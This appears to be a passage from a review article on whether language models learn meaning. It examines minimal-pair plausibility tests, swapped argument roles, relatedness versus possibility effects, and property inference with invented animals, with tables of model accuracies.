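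All eight models responded strongly to nonsense, which is partly encouraging for tests of meaning, but Leivada and colleagues doubt that this reflects understanding. They suggest that "cold laptops" is a very weak match to anything in the training text, and that a model can detect this mechanically. They liken this to philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding them.

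This explanation doesn't account for why one unfamiliar phrase is a weaker match than another. Glasses of cold tears and glasses of cold laptops must both be very rare in text. But the estimates imply that sentences like the laptop one were more surprising in every model, after adjusting for word frequency and length. To produce that difference, a model has to generalise from how people use "tears" and "laptops" elsewhere, perhaps from the fact that tears flow and fill things. Whether this counts as knowledge of meaning depends on how meaning is defined.

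### Form without reference

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model which learns from form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning" (quoted in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, 2026). Form is the text itself, and they define meaning as the relation between the text and what its speaker intends to communicate. A language model is given only the text. Because this objection is about the model and not its test scores, it would stand even if every score were perfect.

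They illustrate it with an octopus that eavesdrops on a conversation between two people and learns to use their words correctly. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, explain where the octopus fails. If it has to pick out a coconut, its skill with the word is no help, because it has linked the word only to other words. Likewise, a model could rank the laptop pair correctly even if "laptop" stands for nothing to the model.

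The argument applies most directly to base models trained only on text, which many minimal-pair studies use. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the argument makes no strong prediction about models that also learn from images, or from further training to produce something other than text.

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume reference is the key to meaning without showing it. "Justice" is meaningful but has no object to point at, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Even for a concrete term like "postage stamp", reference explains only part of the meaning. A country could make its stamps from glass, or replace them with radio tags inside the envelope, and people would still recognise them as stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

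Conceptual role theory holds that a word's meaning lies largely in how its concept relates to other concepts, as the concept of a postage stamp relates to payment, letters and delivery. Text contains evidence of these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. They also cite a study in which a model trained on text captured much of how similar colours are to one another, without being shown any.

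If Piantadosi and Hill are right, minimal pairs test part of what meaning consists of. They say that a model that assigns a high probability to people affixing stamps to letters has already acquired part of the concept of a stamp. By the same reasoning, a model that assigns a higher probability to teachers buying laptops than to laptops buying teachers has acquired part of the concept of a laptop. But they locate meaning in how a system's internal states relate to one another, and a correct ranking is only indirect evidence of that. They also concede that reference matters for some concepts, and that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including what one looks like.

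Mandelkern and Linzen offer a different reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They accept that words need a connection to things but deny that each speaker has to supply it. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him or knowing much about him, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to Peano. A model's words come from text with the same kind of history, so they may refer too, even if the model has no access to that history. Leivada and colleagues accept that a model's output can be about the world in this sense, but they deny that the model grasps the connection, so an argument that its words refer does not yet show that it understands them.

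*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) cites a proof that a learner can reproduce the meanings of certain artificial languages from form, provided it can check whether two expressions are equivalent. The study then showed that language models can do this in practice. These languages are "strongly transparent", which means that an expression has the same meaning wherever it appears. English is not, because "it" or "the teacher" can refer to different things in different sentences. The result refutes the claim that meaning can never be learned from form, but leaves open how much a model can learn from ordinary text.

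Bender and Koller can accept all the accuracies that minimal-pair studies report, because the octopus in their thought experiment would also pass the tests if it had read enough text. The disagreement is about whether passing has anything to do with meaning. On a closely related question, a 2022 survey described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found that about half of the language-technology researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The same work cites Ellie Pavlick's argument that thought experiments alone can't settle the question, and that researchers should examine whether models' internal representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide.

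## Evidence from sentences with the same words in swapped roles

When two sentences contain the same words in swapped roles, as in the laptop pair, a model has to use word order to tell which one is sensible. Kauf and colleagues tested this in the 2023 version of their study of event knowledge. The models were nearly always right when the swap made the event impossible, but they got about one pair in five wrong when the swap only made it unlikely.

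### Accuracy on three sets of sentences

BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in hidden words, have about 350 million parameters each. The other three models read from left to right: GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and MPT-30B (30 billion), which was new in 2023. Kauf and colleagues also ran four simpler systems on the same pairs:

- TinyLSTM is a small neural network that learned to predict the next word from only a million words of text.
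- Syntax-PPMI adds up two association scores, one for the verb with this subject and one for the verb with this object.
- ThematicFit finds 20 nouns that typically serve as the object of this subject and verb, averages their embeddings, and measures how close the actual object is to that average.
- The Structured Distributional Model (SDM) makes a similar comparison for both the subject and the object, using a large record of which words fill which roles together.

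The table gives pair accuracy for people and the five language models. The first two columns show two kinds of swap, both from the main sentence set.

| | Impossible swaps | Unlikely swaps | One word replaced | Small set of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less plausible sentence | The laptop bought the teacher | The boy tutored the nanny | The actor won the battle | The criminal is arresting the cop |
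| Pairs | 128 | 129 | 395 | 38 |
| People | 100% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| MPT-30B | 97% | 84% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% | 88% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% | 91% | 79% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% | 86% | 89% |
| Average of the models | 96% | 78% | 89% | 85% |

For people, a pair counts as correct if the sensible sentence has the higher average rating. Averaging removes most of the mistakes and odd opinions of individual raters, so the human figures are a demanding standard.

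Among the simpler systems, SDM ranked 90% of the impossible-swap pairs correctly, tinyLSTM 80%, thematicFit 73% and syntax-PPMI 66%. A record of which nouns fill which roles is therefore enough to get most of these pairs right, and the language models' 93% to 98% is only modest evidence that they use anything more. On the unlikely swaps, SDM fell to about 50%, which is chance, and thematicFit, at 62%, was the only simpler system to do better than chance. The language models' 74% to 84% on these pairs is more impressive than their higher scores on the impossible swaps, because simple associations between verbs and nouns help so little with the unlikely ones.

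The models did about as well on passive versions of the swapped sentences, so a preference for openings about people can't explain their success.

Kauf and colleagues also compared seven left-to-right models, from 82 million to 30 billion parameters. Even the smallest did well on the impossible swaps. Accuracy on the unlikely swaps rose with model size, but the largest model still scored 11 points below people.

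### Animacy, rare words and unclear labels

The impossible and unlikely swaps differ in more than how strange the result is. Nearly all the impossible swaps violate animacy, while the unlikely ones involve two people. The unlikely swaps also use slightly rarer words, and raters found them less clear-cut. Kauf and colleagues used their second and third sentence sets to check whether these differences explain the gap in accuracy.

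In the next table, the rating gap is the average difference between people's ratings of the two sentences in a pair, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. Word frequency is the average logarithm of how often the words occur in a large collection of books.

| | Rating gap | Word frequency | Average model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible swaps | 0.78 | 11.1 | 96% |
| Unlikely swaps | 0.38 | 10.8 | 78% |
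| One word replaced | 0.55 | 11.5 | 89% |
| Small set of swaps | 0.76 | 11.9 | 85% |

Like the laptop pairs, the second set, in which one word is replaced, describes living beings acting on things, but its less plausible events are merely unlikely. Models averaged 89% on this set and 96% on the laptop pairs, even though this set's words were more common. If a living doer and a lifeless object were enough for models to do well, they should have done equally well on both sets. Neither rare words nor the mix of participants can therefore fully explain the gap.

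Almost all the impossible events in this comparison are animacy violations, so the results can't show whether models are good at recognising impossible events in general or only nouns that don't suit a verb. Kauf and colleagues suspect that the models rely on selectional restrictions, the requirements a verb places on its nouns (whoever buys something must be alive, for example). They suggest testing impossible events that meet these requirements, such as "The man was killed twice". Until someone runs that test, it's safer to describe the gap as one between animacy violations and other implausible events.

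The third set swaps two living participants, usually people, but its pairs are much clearer than the nanny and boy example. Raters' scores for the two sentences differed almost as much as they did for the laptop pairs, and the words are more common than in any other set. Average accuracy was still only 85%, which suggests that swaps between people are hard for the models even when human raters find them easy. This was 11 points lower than for the impossible swaps, but with 38 pairs, the difference is a little under two standard errors. The small number of pairs also explains why MPT-30B and BERT, at 89%, were not significantly worse than the human raters. Each model still got four pairs wrong that raters found easy.

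Unclear labels explain only a little of the gap. In seven of the 129 unlikely swaps, people's average ratings contradicted the researchers' label. Even if MPT-30B also contradicted the label on all seven, dropping them would raise its accuracy only from 84% to about 89%, while people's accuracy would rise to 100%.

Kauf and colleagues suggest another possible explanation besides reporting bias, which is that the models partly confuse the roles. When a sentence has two human participants, English relies on word order to show who acts on whom, whereas Spanish puts a preposition before a human object. People sometimes read an implausible sentence as the plausible one with the nouns swapped. A model that did something similar would score the two orders too much alike.

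### Correct rankings from unreliable scores

Pair accuracy compares two sentences with the same words. Kauf and colleagues also looked at all the scores together, where the effect of plausibility was much harder to see. They rescaled people's ratings and the models' scores to run from 0 to 1. For the impossible swaps, sensible and senseless sentences differed on average by 0.78 in people's ratings but only 0.19 in the models' scores. For the unlikely swaps, the differences were 0.38 and 0.06. Many senseless sentences therefore scored higher than sensible ones from other pairs.

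Their regression, which adjusts for word frequency and length, gave similar results. Making an event unlikely lowered people's ratings by 0.38 and the models' scores by an average of 0.07. Making it impossible lowered them by a further 0.37 for people and 0.13 for the models. Sentence length or noun frequency also affected every model's scores, but neither had a significant effect on people's ratings.

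A plausibility rating is meant to measure one thing, so differences in plausibility take up most of the scale. A log probability also depends on how rare the words are and how many there are, which widens the range of scores. A difference of several units between two sentences can therefore be a small fraction of the whole range and still put them in the right order every time. So these results don't show that the models are only a fifth as sensitive to plausibility as people are.

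The same reasoning explains how BERT could rank 77% of the pairs with an unlikely swap correctly even though its scores for the two versions correlated at 0.95. A correlation shows whether items that score high in one order also score high in the other. If every senseless sentence scored exactly five units below its partner, the correlation would be 1 and pair accuracy would be 100%.

Kauf and colleagues also checked whether scores stay the same when the wording changes but the event doesn't. Between active and passive versions of a sentence, the correlation was 0.96 for people and between 0.79 and 0.93 for the models. They take this as a sign that the models generalise across sentence structures, but active and passive versions share their nouns and verb, so even a model that ignored the roles could show a high correlation. BERT's correlation was 0.93 between active and passive versions,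 which mean the same, and 0.95 between unlikely swaps, which mean opposite things. The models' accuracy on passive pairs is better evidence, because shared words can't produce it.

Synonyms remove most of the shared words. For example, "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The instructor purchased the computer". People's ratings of the two wordings correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 (BERT) to 0.56 (MPT-30B and RoBERTa). These invented log probabilities show how a model can rank every pair correctly and still have a low correlation:

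| Original words | Sensible | Senseless | Synonyms | Sensible | Senseless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher, bought, laptop | −23 | −28 | instructor, purchased, computer | −33 | −38 |
| author, finished, novel | −30 | −35 | writer, completed, book | −25 | −30 |

The sensible sentence scores 5 higher than its counterpart in all four pairs, so pair accuracy is 100%. But replacing words with synonyms lowers both scores for the first event by 10 and raises both scores for the second by 5. Across the four sentences, the correlation between the original and reworded scores is −0.38.

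In this example, the model's predictions depend on who does what, regardless of the wording. The low correlation shows only that a single sentence's log probability is a poor measure of plausibility, and of grammaticality too.

Kauf and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that weak agreement across synonyms challenges the idea that models have robust knowledge of events. They may be right, but the correlation of raw scores can't establish this. A better test would measure the difference in score between the two sentences in each pair and check whether it stays similar when synonyms replace the words. In the invented example, that difference stays exactly the same.

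### What the models got wrong

At least three of the five models failed on each of 19 pairs from the main set, and 18 of these pairs swapped two people or other living beings. In general, more models failed on pairs that raters found less clear. About a third of the 19 pairs had rating gaps below 0.1 or ratings that contradicted the label, so a wrong answer on those means little, but failures on some of the others are harder to explain this way.

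"The craftsman taught the trainee" had a rating gap of 0.54, but only one model scored it above "The trainee taught the craftsman". Kauf and colleagues see this as a failure to recognise that a trainee is typically the one being taught. Yet at least three models correctly ranked "The artisan trained the apprentice", from the same set, above its reversed version. The models had evidently captured something about who trains whom, but it didn't carry over to a similar event described in different words. This is better evidence of a problem with synonyms than the low correlations are, although it is a single case and raters also found the apprentice pair clearer.

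Raters were even surer about "The principal scolded the child", with a gap of 0.61, but only two models ranked it above the reverse. The opening words may be the cause. "The child" is a common way to start a sentence about a person, whereas "The principal" can also lead into "reason" or "investigator". In a left-to-right model, both facts could lower the sensible sentence's score relative to the reverse before the model reaches the verb.

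### Later tests of swapped roles

In 2024, Kauf and colleagues scored the same kinds of pairs with Mistral, Falcon and a smaller MPT. Each model had 7 billion parameters and was tested in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Accuracy was 93% to 97% on the impossible swaps and 71% to 82% on the unlikely ones, so the gap remained. The smaller MPT scored 71% on the unlikely swaps, compared with 84% for MPT-30B the year before. But the base version of Mistral, which is the same size as the smaller MPT, reached 82%, so size isn't the only factor.

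Instruction tuning did not consistently improve results, and it lowered Mistral's accuracy on the unlikely swaps to 73%. *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, a short companion paper by Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues, traces the tuned models' weaker results mainly to sentences in the active voice.

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, object that the success on the laptop pairs may come from animacy alone. They also object to scoring whole sentences, because the total mixes the effect of the roles with everything else. They describe the 2023 models as succeeding only when one participant is alive and the other isn't, which overstates the problem, since accuracy on swaps between two people was well above chance. But their own design does isolate the roles better.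 It puts both nouns before the verb and measures surprisal at the verb alone:

| Change | Items | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles swapped | 120 | which customer the waitress **served** | which waitress the customer **served** |
| Noun replaced | 120 | which illustrator the author had **hired** | which readers the author had **hired** |
| Verb form changed | 96 | The hearty meal was **devoured** | The hearty meal was **devouring** |

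The measure is the verb's surprisal in the implausible version minus its surprisal in the plausible one. Seven versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa all showed a smaller effect for swapped roles than for a replaced noun. The smallest GPT-2 showed no effect for swapped roles. Larger models did better, but the largest had fewer than a billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about recent models.

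In people, the N400, a brain response that reflects how unexpected a word is, hardly changes at "served" when the waitress and the customer swap roles, although people notice the problem soon afterwards. The N400 doesn't change at "devouring" either, whereas every model showed its largest effect there. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models lack the general way of working out roles that people seem to have. The comparison isn't quite even, because "devoured" and "devouring" are different words with different frequencies. A meal that devours something is also an animacy violation, the kind of error that the earlier results suggest models detect most easily.

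*Decomposition of surprisal* (2024), which also used sentences from these reading experiments, reports that GPT-2 tends to underestimate how surprising the swapped version is. When people complete such sentences, they supply the expected verb far more often in the normal order than in the swapped one. GPT-2's weak response to the swap is therefore a shortcoming, even though it resembles people's first reactions.

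A different approach is to remove plausibility altogether and ask whether a model represents the roles. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used sentences in which either participant could perform the action, such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared it with a passive sentence that means the same and with a swapped sentence that means the opposite:

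- The author was saved by the lawyer.
- The author saved the lawyer.

For 94 such sentences, they compared the internal states that BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon produced for the original, swapped and passive versions. In all four models, the original was closer to the swapped sentence than to the passive one. People rated the original as more similar to the passive sentence, which has the same meaning.

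This shows that sentence structure affects the models' internal states more than roles do, but not that the roles are missing. To predict the next word, a model has to keep track of grammar as well as meaning. In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues found that the roles were hard to read from most of BERT's internal states but much easier from some of its attention heads, the parts that control how words influence one another. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) reused the 2023 swaps with newer models of up to 13 billion parameters. They found that in all but the smallest models, internal states separated kinds of events at least as well as sentence probabilities did.

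Developers increasingly restrict access to token probabilities, so researchers who test the largest models usually have to ask them questions instead. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, questioned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 about sentences that nest one clause inside another, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". The implausible versions have the same structure but give participants one another's actions, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

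Asked who did something to whom, the models answered 74.6% of the questions correctly for plausible sentences and 59.5% for implausible ones. The difference depended heavily on how many clauses the sentence contained. These are Claude's results on the easier questions, which ask what someone did or who did it:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| One nested clause | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Six nested clauses | 80.9% | 43.0% |
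| Six nested clauses, with written reasoning first | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Claude could nearly always work out who did what in sentences with one nested clause, even when the event was strange. With six, it seems to have relied on what usually happens, and reasoning step by step removed most of the difference between plausible and strange sentences. Gemini and DeepSeek, however, gained more from reasoning on the plausible sentences. The plausible and strange sentences also use different nouns and verbs, so they are less closely matched than the swapped pairs. Madhusudan and colleagues tested only 24 people, each on a single sentence, which is too few for a reliable comparison with the models.

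These questions measure something different from the probability tests. A model must have learned that boys seldom tutor nannies to give "The boy tutored the nanny" a low probability, but it must rely on the sentence's wording instead to answer "Who tutored the nanny?" A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

Questions about arbitrary facts avoid this conflict. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), each text contains two facts, such as that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, followed by a question about what Ruby eats. Every model answered all the questions in the calibration set correctly, with both active and passive sentences. World knowledge can't help here, because nothing about the name Ruby suggests tuna. But the models could have answered without working out the roles, by finding the food mentioned in the same sentence as Ruby. A stricter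 test would be to follow "Ruby hired Simon" with a question about who hired whom, because either person could have done the hiring.

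## Evidence from pairs where word association favours the senseless sentence

The two sentences in a swapped-role pair contain the same words, so association with the topic favours neither. In a harder test, association favours the senseless sentence. If a model still gives the sensible sentence the higher probability, association can't be the reason. When Michaelov and colleagues ran this test on base models, every model scored below 50% on the hardest English comparison.

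### Three possible endings against two impossible ones

The test uses the five endings to the sentence about who discovered the cure for the disease. The event is possible with "doctor", "patient" or "guest", but not with "medication" or "stamp". Each comparison has 154 English pairs built on this pattern.

The table shows how often the fully trained Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

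| Possible ending | Against "medication" (related) | Against "stamp" (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| patient (atypical, related) | 71.0% | 96.1% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | 28.4% | 74.8% |

Replacing an unrelated senseless ending with a related one lowers the model's accuracy by only 6.5 points when the possible ending is typical, but by 46 points when the possible ending is atypical and unrelated. With those atypical endings, the model then assigns the senseless sentence a higher probability in about seven pairs out of ten.

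A score of 28% is more informative than a score of 50%. A model could score 50% because it can't tell the sentences apart, or because several small influences cancel out across the pairs. But a model that was only guessing would score 28% or lower on 154 pairs less than once in a million tries, so something must be consistently pushing the choices towards the senseless sentence. The score alone doesn't show whether the cause is relatedness or some other property that the impossible words share, such as being more common.

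The other models followed the same pattern. Michaelov and colleagues describe 35 base models and list English scores for 40, the largest with 14 billion parameters. On "guest" against "medication", scores ranged from 16.8% for Gemma 2 9B to 42.6% for a small BLOOM model and averaged 32%. Although Gemma 2 9B scored lowest here, it ranked "doctor" above "stamp" in every pair.

The Mandarin pairs differ in the verb. A student "hung" the maths problem, which is odd but possible, or "baffled" it, which is impossible because a problem has no mind. The 25 models trained on Mandarin chose the possible sentence 34% of the time on average. But they also averaged only 55% when neither verb was related to the context, as with "hung" and "restrained". The Mandarin results therefore suggest that the models strongly favour related words, and give little sign that they distinguish possible events from impossible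 ones. There were only 57 pairs per comparison, and the original experimenters didn't report having people rate these sentences for plausibility, so some of the labels may be doubtful.

### Possibility still counts, but relatedness counts more

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may rely on typicality and relatedness "rather than actual world knowledge". The English scores support a weaker conclusion. Pythia 6.9B chose the possible sentence 71% of the time when both endings were related ("patient" and "medication") and 75% of the time when both were unrelated ("guest" and "stamp"), although relatedness can't help much in either case.

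A rough calculation shows how the two influences compare. Suppose that being possible raises a sentence's score by p and being related raises it by r, both measured against how much the score differences vary from pair to pair. If that variation follows a bell curve, then:

"patient" over "stamp": Φ(p + r) = 0.961, so p + r = 1.76

"guest" over "medication": Φ(p − r) = 0.284, so p − r = −0.57

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Solving the two equations gives p = 0.60 and r = 1.17, so relatedness counts for about twice as much as possibility. The calculation also predicts an accuracy of 72% when relatedness is equal, close to the 71% and 75% that the model scored. Because p includes the effect of any difference between the living discoverers and the lifeless ones, it isn't a pure measure of the model's sensitivity to what can happen.

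### Larger models and longer training

Larger models trained on more text usually do better on tests like these, so Michaelov and colleagues checked whether the problem goes away with scale. They used ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and scored 20 saved copies of each from different points in training. These are the results for Pythia 6.9B at five of those points:

| Tokens of training text | "doctor" over "stamp" | "doctor" over "medication" | "guest" over "stamp" | "guest" over "medication" |
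|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41.9% | 44.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| 2 billion | 69.0% | 57.4% | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| 16 billion | 98.1% | 85.8% | 75.5% | 29.0% |
| 64 billion | 100% | 92.3% | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| 286 billion | 99.4% | 92.9% | 74.8% | 28.4% |

The untrained model scored near chance on the hardest comparison, so its later preference for "medication" came from training. During training, its score on this comparison fluctuated but never rose above chance, while its scores on the other three improved.

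Size didn't help either. The smallest Pythia model scored 29.7% on the hardest comparison and the largest 29.0%. This looks as if 800 times as many parameters had made no difference, but the same calculation as before suggests otherwise:

| Model | Effect of possibility (p) | Effect of relatedness (r) | r − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.54 | 1.09 | 0.55 |

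The small model hardly distinguished possible from impossible endings. The large model was more sensitive to this distinction, but its sensitivity to relatedness was also greater by almost the same amount. Accuracy on the hardest comparison depends on the difference between these two effects, which stayed the same, so a flat score on this comparison can hide real learning.

Outside the Pythia family, neither larger size nor newer training methods consistently improved scores. The 13-billion-parameter mGPT did worse than the 1.3-billion version, and Gemma 2 9B scored 16.8%, compared with 41.3% for the older Gemma 7B. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so we can't tell from it whether the much larger models of 2026 still make this mistake.

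### Relatedness or word frequency

To separate relatedness from other influences, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts whether a model ranks an English pair correctly. They measured relatedness with latent semantic analysis, which uses the texts that words appear in to estimate how related they are, and typicality with people's plausibility ratings. The regression also included the frequency of each critical word.

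Accuracy rose with the relatedness, typicality and frequency of the possible word, and fell with those of the impossible word. The next table gives the chi-squared statistic for removing each predictor from the regression. A larger number means the regression fitted the data worse without that predictor.

| Predictor | Possible word | Impossible word |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 176 | 198 |
| Typicality | 129 | 127 |
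| Frequency | 394 | 303 |

Relatedness therefore had an effect that frequency and typicality can't explain. But removing frequency from the regression worsened the fit most, and Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge frequency as a possible confound that needs further study. The regression doesn't show how the models would score on "guest" against "medication" if the two words were equally common. They might still score below chance, or close to it. A new set of pairs matched for frequency would settle this better than a correction to the scores.

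Frequency is a less likely explanation for the models' success when relatedness is equal. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), a separate study of how models change during training, found that models learn word frequency very early and that smaller models continue to depend on it more. If models preferred the possible words because they were common, the smallest Pythia model should have done well on these comparisons. It scored 56% on each, while the largest scored 73.5% on each.

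### Is the preference for related words a mistake?

The same study gives independent evidence that relatedness, or something close to it, influences predictions in ordinary text. It covered 1,418 saved copies of models and tens of thousands of words in sentences from the web. Words closer in meaning to their context tended to get higher probabilities, even after adjusting for each word's frequency and for how often it follows the four words before it. The pattern appeared early in training and remained to the end. This correlation doesn't show that the models compute relatedness as such.

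Learning this pattern helps a model predict text, because the next word in a coherent text is usually related to the words before it. Michaelov and colleagues call relatedness a heuristic (a rule of thumb) that works in most sentences but fails in the ones they chose. The term implies that a model with more knowledge of the world would rank their pairs differently, which isn't certain.

One reason a model might expect "medication" is that the sentence could continue with "medication's inventor". The full stop at the end of each sentence should correct for this, but the correction may be too small. In this invented example, the model treats a full stop after "medication" as much less likely than one after "guest":

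| Ending | Probability of the noun | Probability of the full stop | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| guest | 0.00002 | 0.4 | 0.000008 |
| medication | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.00002 |

The model's probabilities reflect that something is missing after "medication", but the senseless sentence is still two and a half times as probable. Reporting the two probabilities separately would reveal cases like this.

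A perfect predictor of text would get the full stop right too, but even it might not prefer the sentence with "guest". People almost never write that a guest discovered a cure, unless an earlier sentence has introduced a guest. They almost never write that a medication discovered one either, but they write very often about medications, diseases and cures, and a slip in one of those sentences could produce the senseless version. Both sentences are too rare for anyone to find out which is more common by counting them in real text. A model that prefers "medication" might therefore be predicting text accurately while still distinguishing what can discover things from what can't. The preference would then not be evidence against the model's knowledge, but sentence probability would still be a poor measure of possibility for these pairs.

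Human readers also respond to relatedness. Michaelov and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Metusalem and colleagues that used a story about a visit to an art museum. The visitor gets in after waiting in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". When people complete the sentence, they are equally unlikely to offer "painting" or "toothbrush", but while reading they anticipate "painting" more because it fits the event. People can therefore find a word easier to process without thinking that it makes sense.

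The evidence is less clear for animacy violations. The English sentences come from *Concurrent use of animacy and event-knowledge during comprehension* (Vega-Mendoza, Pickering and Nieuwland, 2021), which measured readers' N400, the brain response to unexpected words. In the first experiment, people also judged whether each sentence was plausible, and related words produced a smaller N400 than unrelated ones for both living and lifeless nouns. In the second, people read without judging, and only animacy affected the N400. An earlier experiment by Paczynski and Kuperberg, with the same design and a plausibility judgment, had found that relatedness reduced the N400 for living nouns but not for lifeless ones.

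Relatedness made an animacy violation easier for people to process in only one of these three experiments. Scoring a sentence's probability is more like the second experiment, since the model isn't asked for a judgment. In that experiment, readers' responses reflected animacy and not relatedness. The comparison with people therefore only partly excuses the models' errors.

People can also make a separate judgment after their first response to a sentence, and the sentence's probability may not reflect everything a model has computed about it. Lepori and colleagues found that newer models' probabilities were systematically misleading on pairs from the same source, but the models' internal states reliably separated possible sentences from impossible ones.

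### Other kinds of impossible event

All the impossible events in this test are animacy violations, which some readers could take figuratively or as the start of a longer, sensible sentence. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues wrote the English items to avoid such readings, and their raters found the impossible sentences less plausible than the possible ones. Figurative readings are therefore unlikely to explain the English results.

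The restriction to animacy is a bigger limit on how far the finding extends. *Shades of Zero* covers events that break a physical law, such as chilling a drink with fire, and events that make no sense, such as chilling it with yesterday. Hu and colleagues scored these with five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The models' probabilities clearly separated the probable, improbable, impossible and senseless events. A simpler system without a neural network didn't separate them, so the models' probabilities didn't just reflect how often such phrases occur.

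During training, another model, OLMo, began to distinguish impossible events from senseless ones before it distinguished improbable events from impossible ones. This fits the earlier finding that models quickly learn which kinds of noun suit a verb.

These results rule out the broad claim that sentence probabilities can't distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. But the items weren't designed to make word association favour the impossible ending, so they don't test that case. Testing it would require pairs such as chilling a drink with "a lemonade recipe" or with "a frozen trout", where the impossible ending is more closely related to drinks than the possible one.

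### Properties of familiar and invented animals

A different way to control for association is to keep the scored words the same and change what comes before them. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, did this with properties of everyday things. For "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly", they compared:

log P(can fly. | A robin) and log P(can fly. | A penguin)

Misra and colleagues took the facts from an existing collection of properties that people had listed for everyday things. They had extended the collection because it had large gaps. For example, people had mentioned breathing for only six of the 152 animals. From the extended collection, they built 49,280 pairs covering 3,645 properties and tested 22 models.

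The wrong answers also varied in how similar they were to the right one. For "has striped patterns", where the right answer was a zebra, the alternatives were a horse, a deer and a giraffe, each the closest match by a different measure of similarity, and a randomly chosen bat. The models did well when the two things were very different, such as a lion and tea for "is a mammal". With similar things, such as a walrus and a shark, accuracy fell by as much as 25 points. GPT-J, the best model on similar pairs, reached only 76%, barely more than the worst model scored on random pairs. It preferred the right answer to all four alternatives 53% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

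A model could still pass by associating "robin" with "fly". The next sets of pairs make this harder by introducing invented animals:

| Set | Sensible text | Senseless text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same, but ending "a dax can fly." | 59.2% |
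| Distractor in between | As in the row above, but with the first two sentences swapped | The same, but ending "a dax can fly." | 47.2% |

On the first set, the models scored slightly above the 67.1% they got on direct statements about the same animals. Some of their correct answers didn't come from sound reasoning. When a model got the direct statement wrong, it still got the version with the invented animal right 41% of the time, although that version depends on the same fact.

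In the last two sets, both texts mention a robin and a penguin, so an association between "robin" and "fly" doesn't favour either one. The model has to work out which invented animal is the robin. Average accuracy fell to 59% when the distractor came first and to chance when it came in between.

The larger left-to-right models did worst with the distractor in between. GPT-J scored 26 points below chance, even on items where it got the underlying fact right. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, also fell below chance on a small sample. These models tended to attach the property to the invented animal mentioned last. This mistake differs from preferring "medication" to "guest" because topic favours neither text here, so the models must have been relying on position. Misra and colleagues didn't test people on these texts. Some people might also confuse a wug with a dax, though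 probably not so consistently in one direction.

### What a few examples change

An unexplained text about wugs and daxes gives a model little indication that it is a reasoning exercise. In *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) therefore put up to six correct examples before each test item, with or without instructions. They tested eight base models and four instruction-tuned ones, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

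If the first animal is the right answer in every example, a model can learn just to choose the first animal. The researchers used two versions of the examples, one where the first animal was always right and one where the last was, and tested each version on items that followed the same order and items that reversed it. A model that had only learned the order would do well on the same-order items and badly on the reversed ones.

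Without examples, the base models again scored near chance on average. With examples, they improved steadily, and many came close to their accuracy on direct statements about real animals. This mostly held whichever order the test items followed. The examples taught the models no facts about the animals in the test, so the models had failed earlier partly because they did not apply the information in this unfamiliar kind of text.

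The improvement was less reliable when the researchers turned the statement into a question. After "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla", they asked which one has a flat tail and compared the probabilities of "wug" and "dax" as answers. Many base models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, followed the order of the examples and sometimes scored below chance when the test items reversed that order. Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the four instruction-tuned models stayed above chance overall, although the tuned version of OLMo tended to choose the first animal even when the correct answer in every example was the last.

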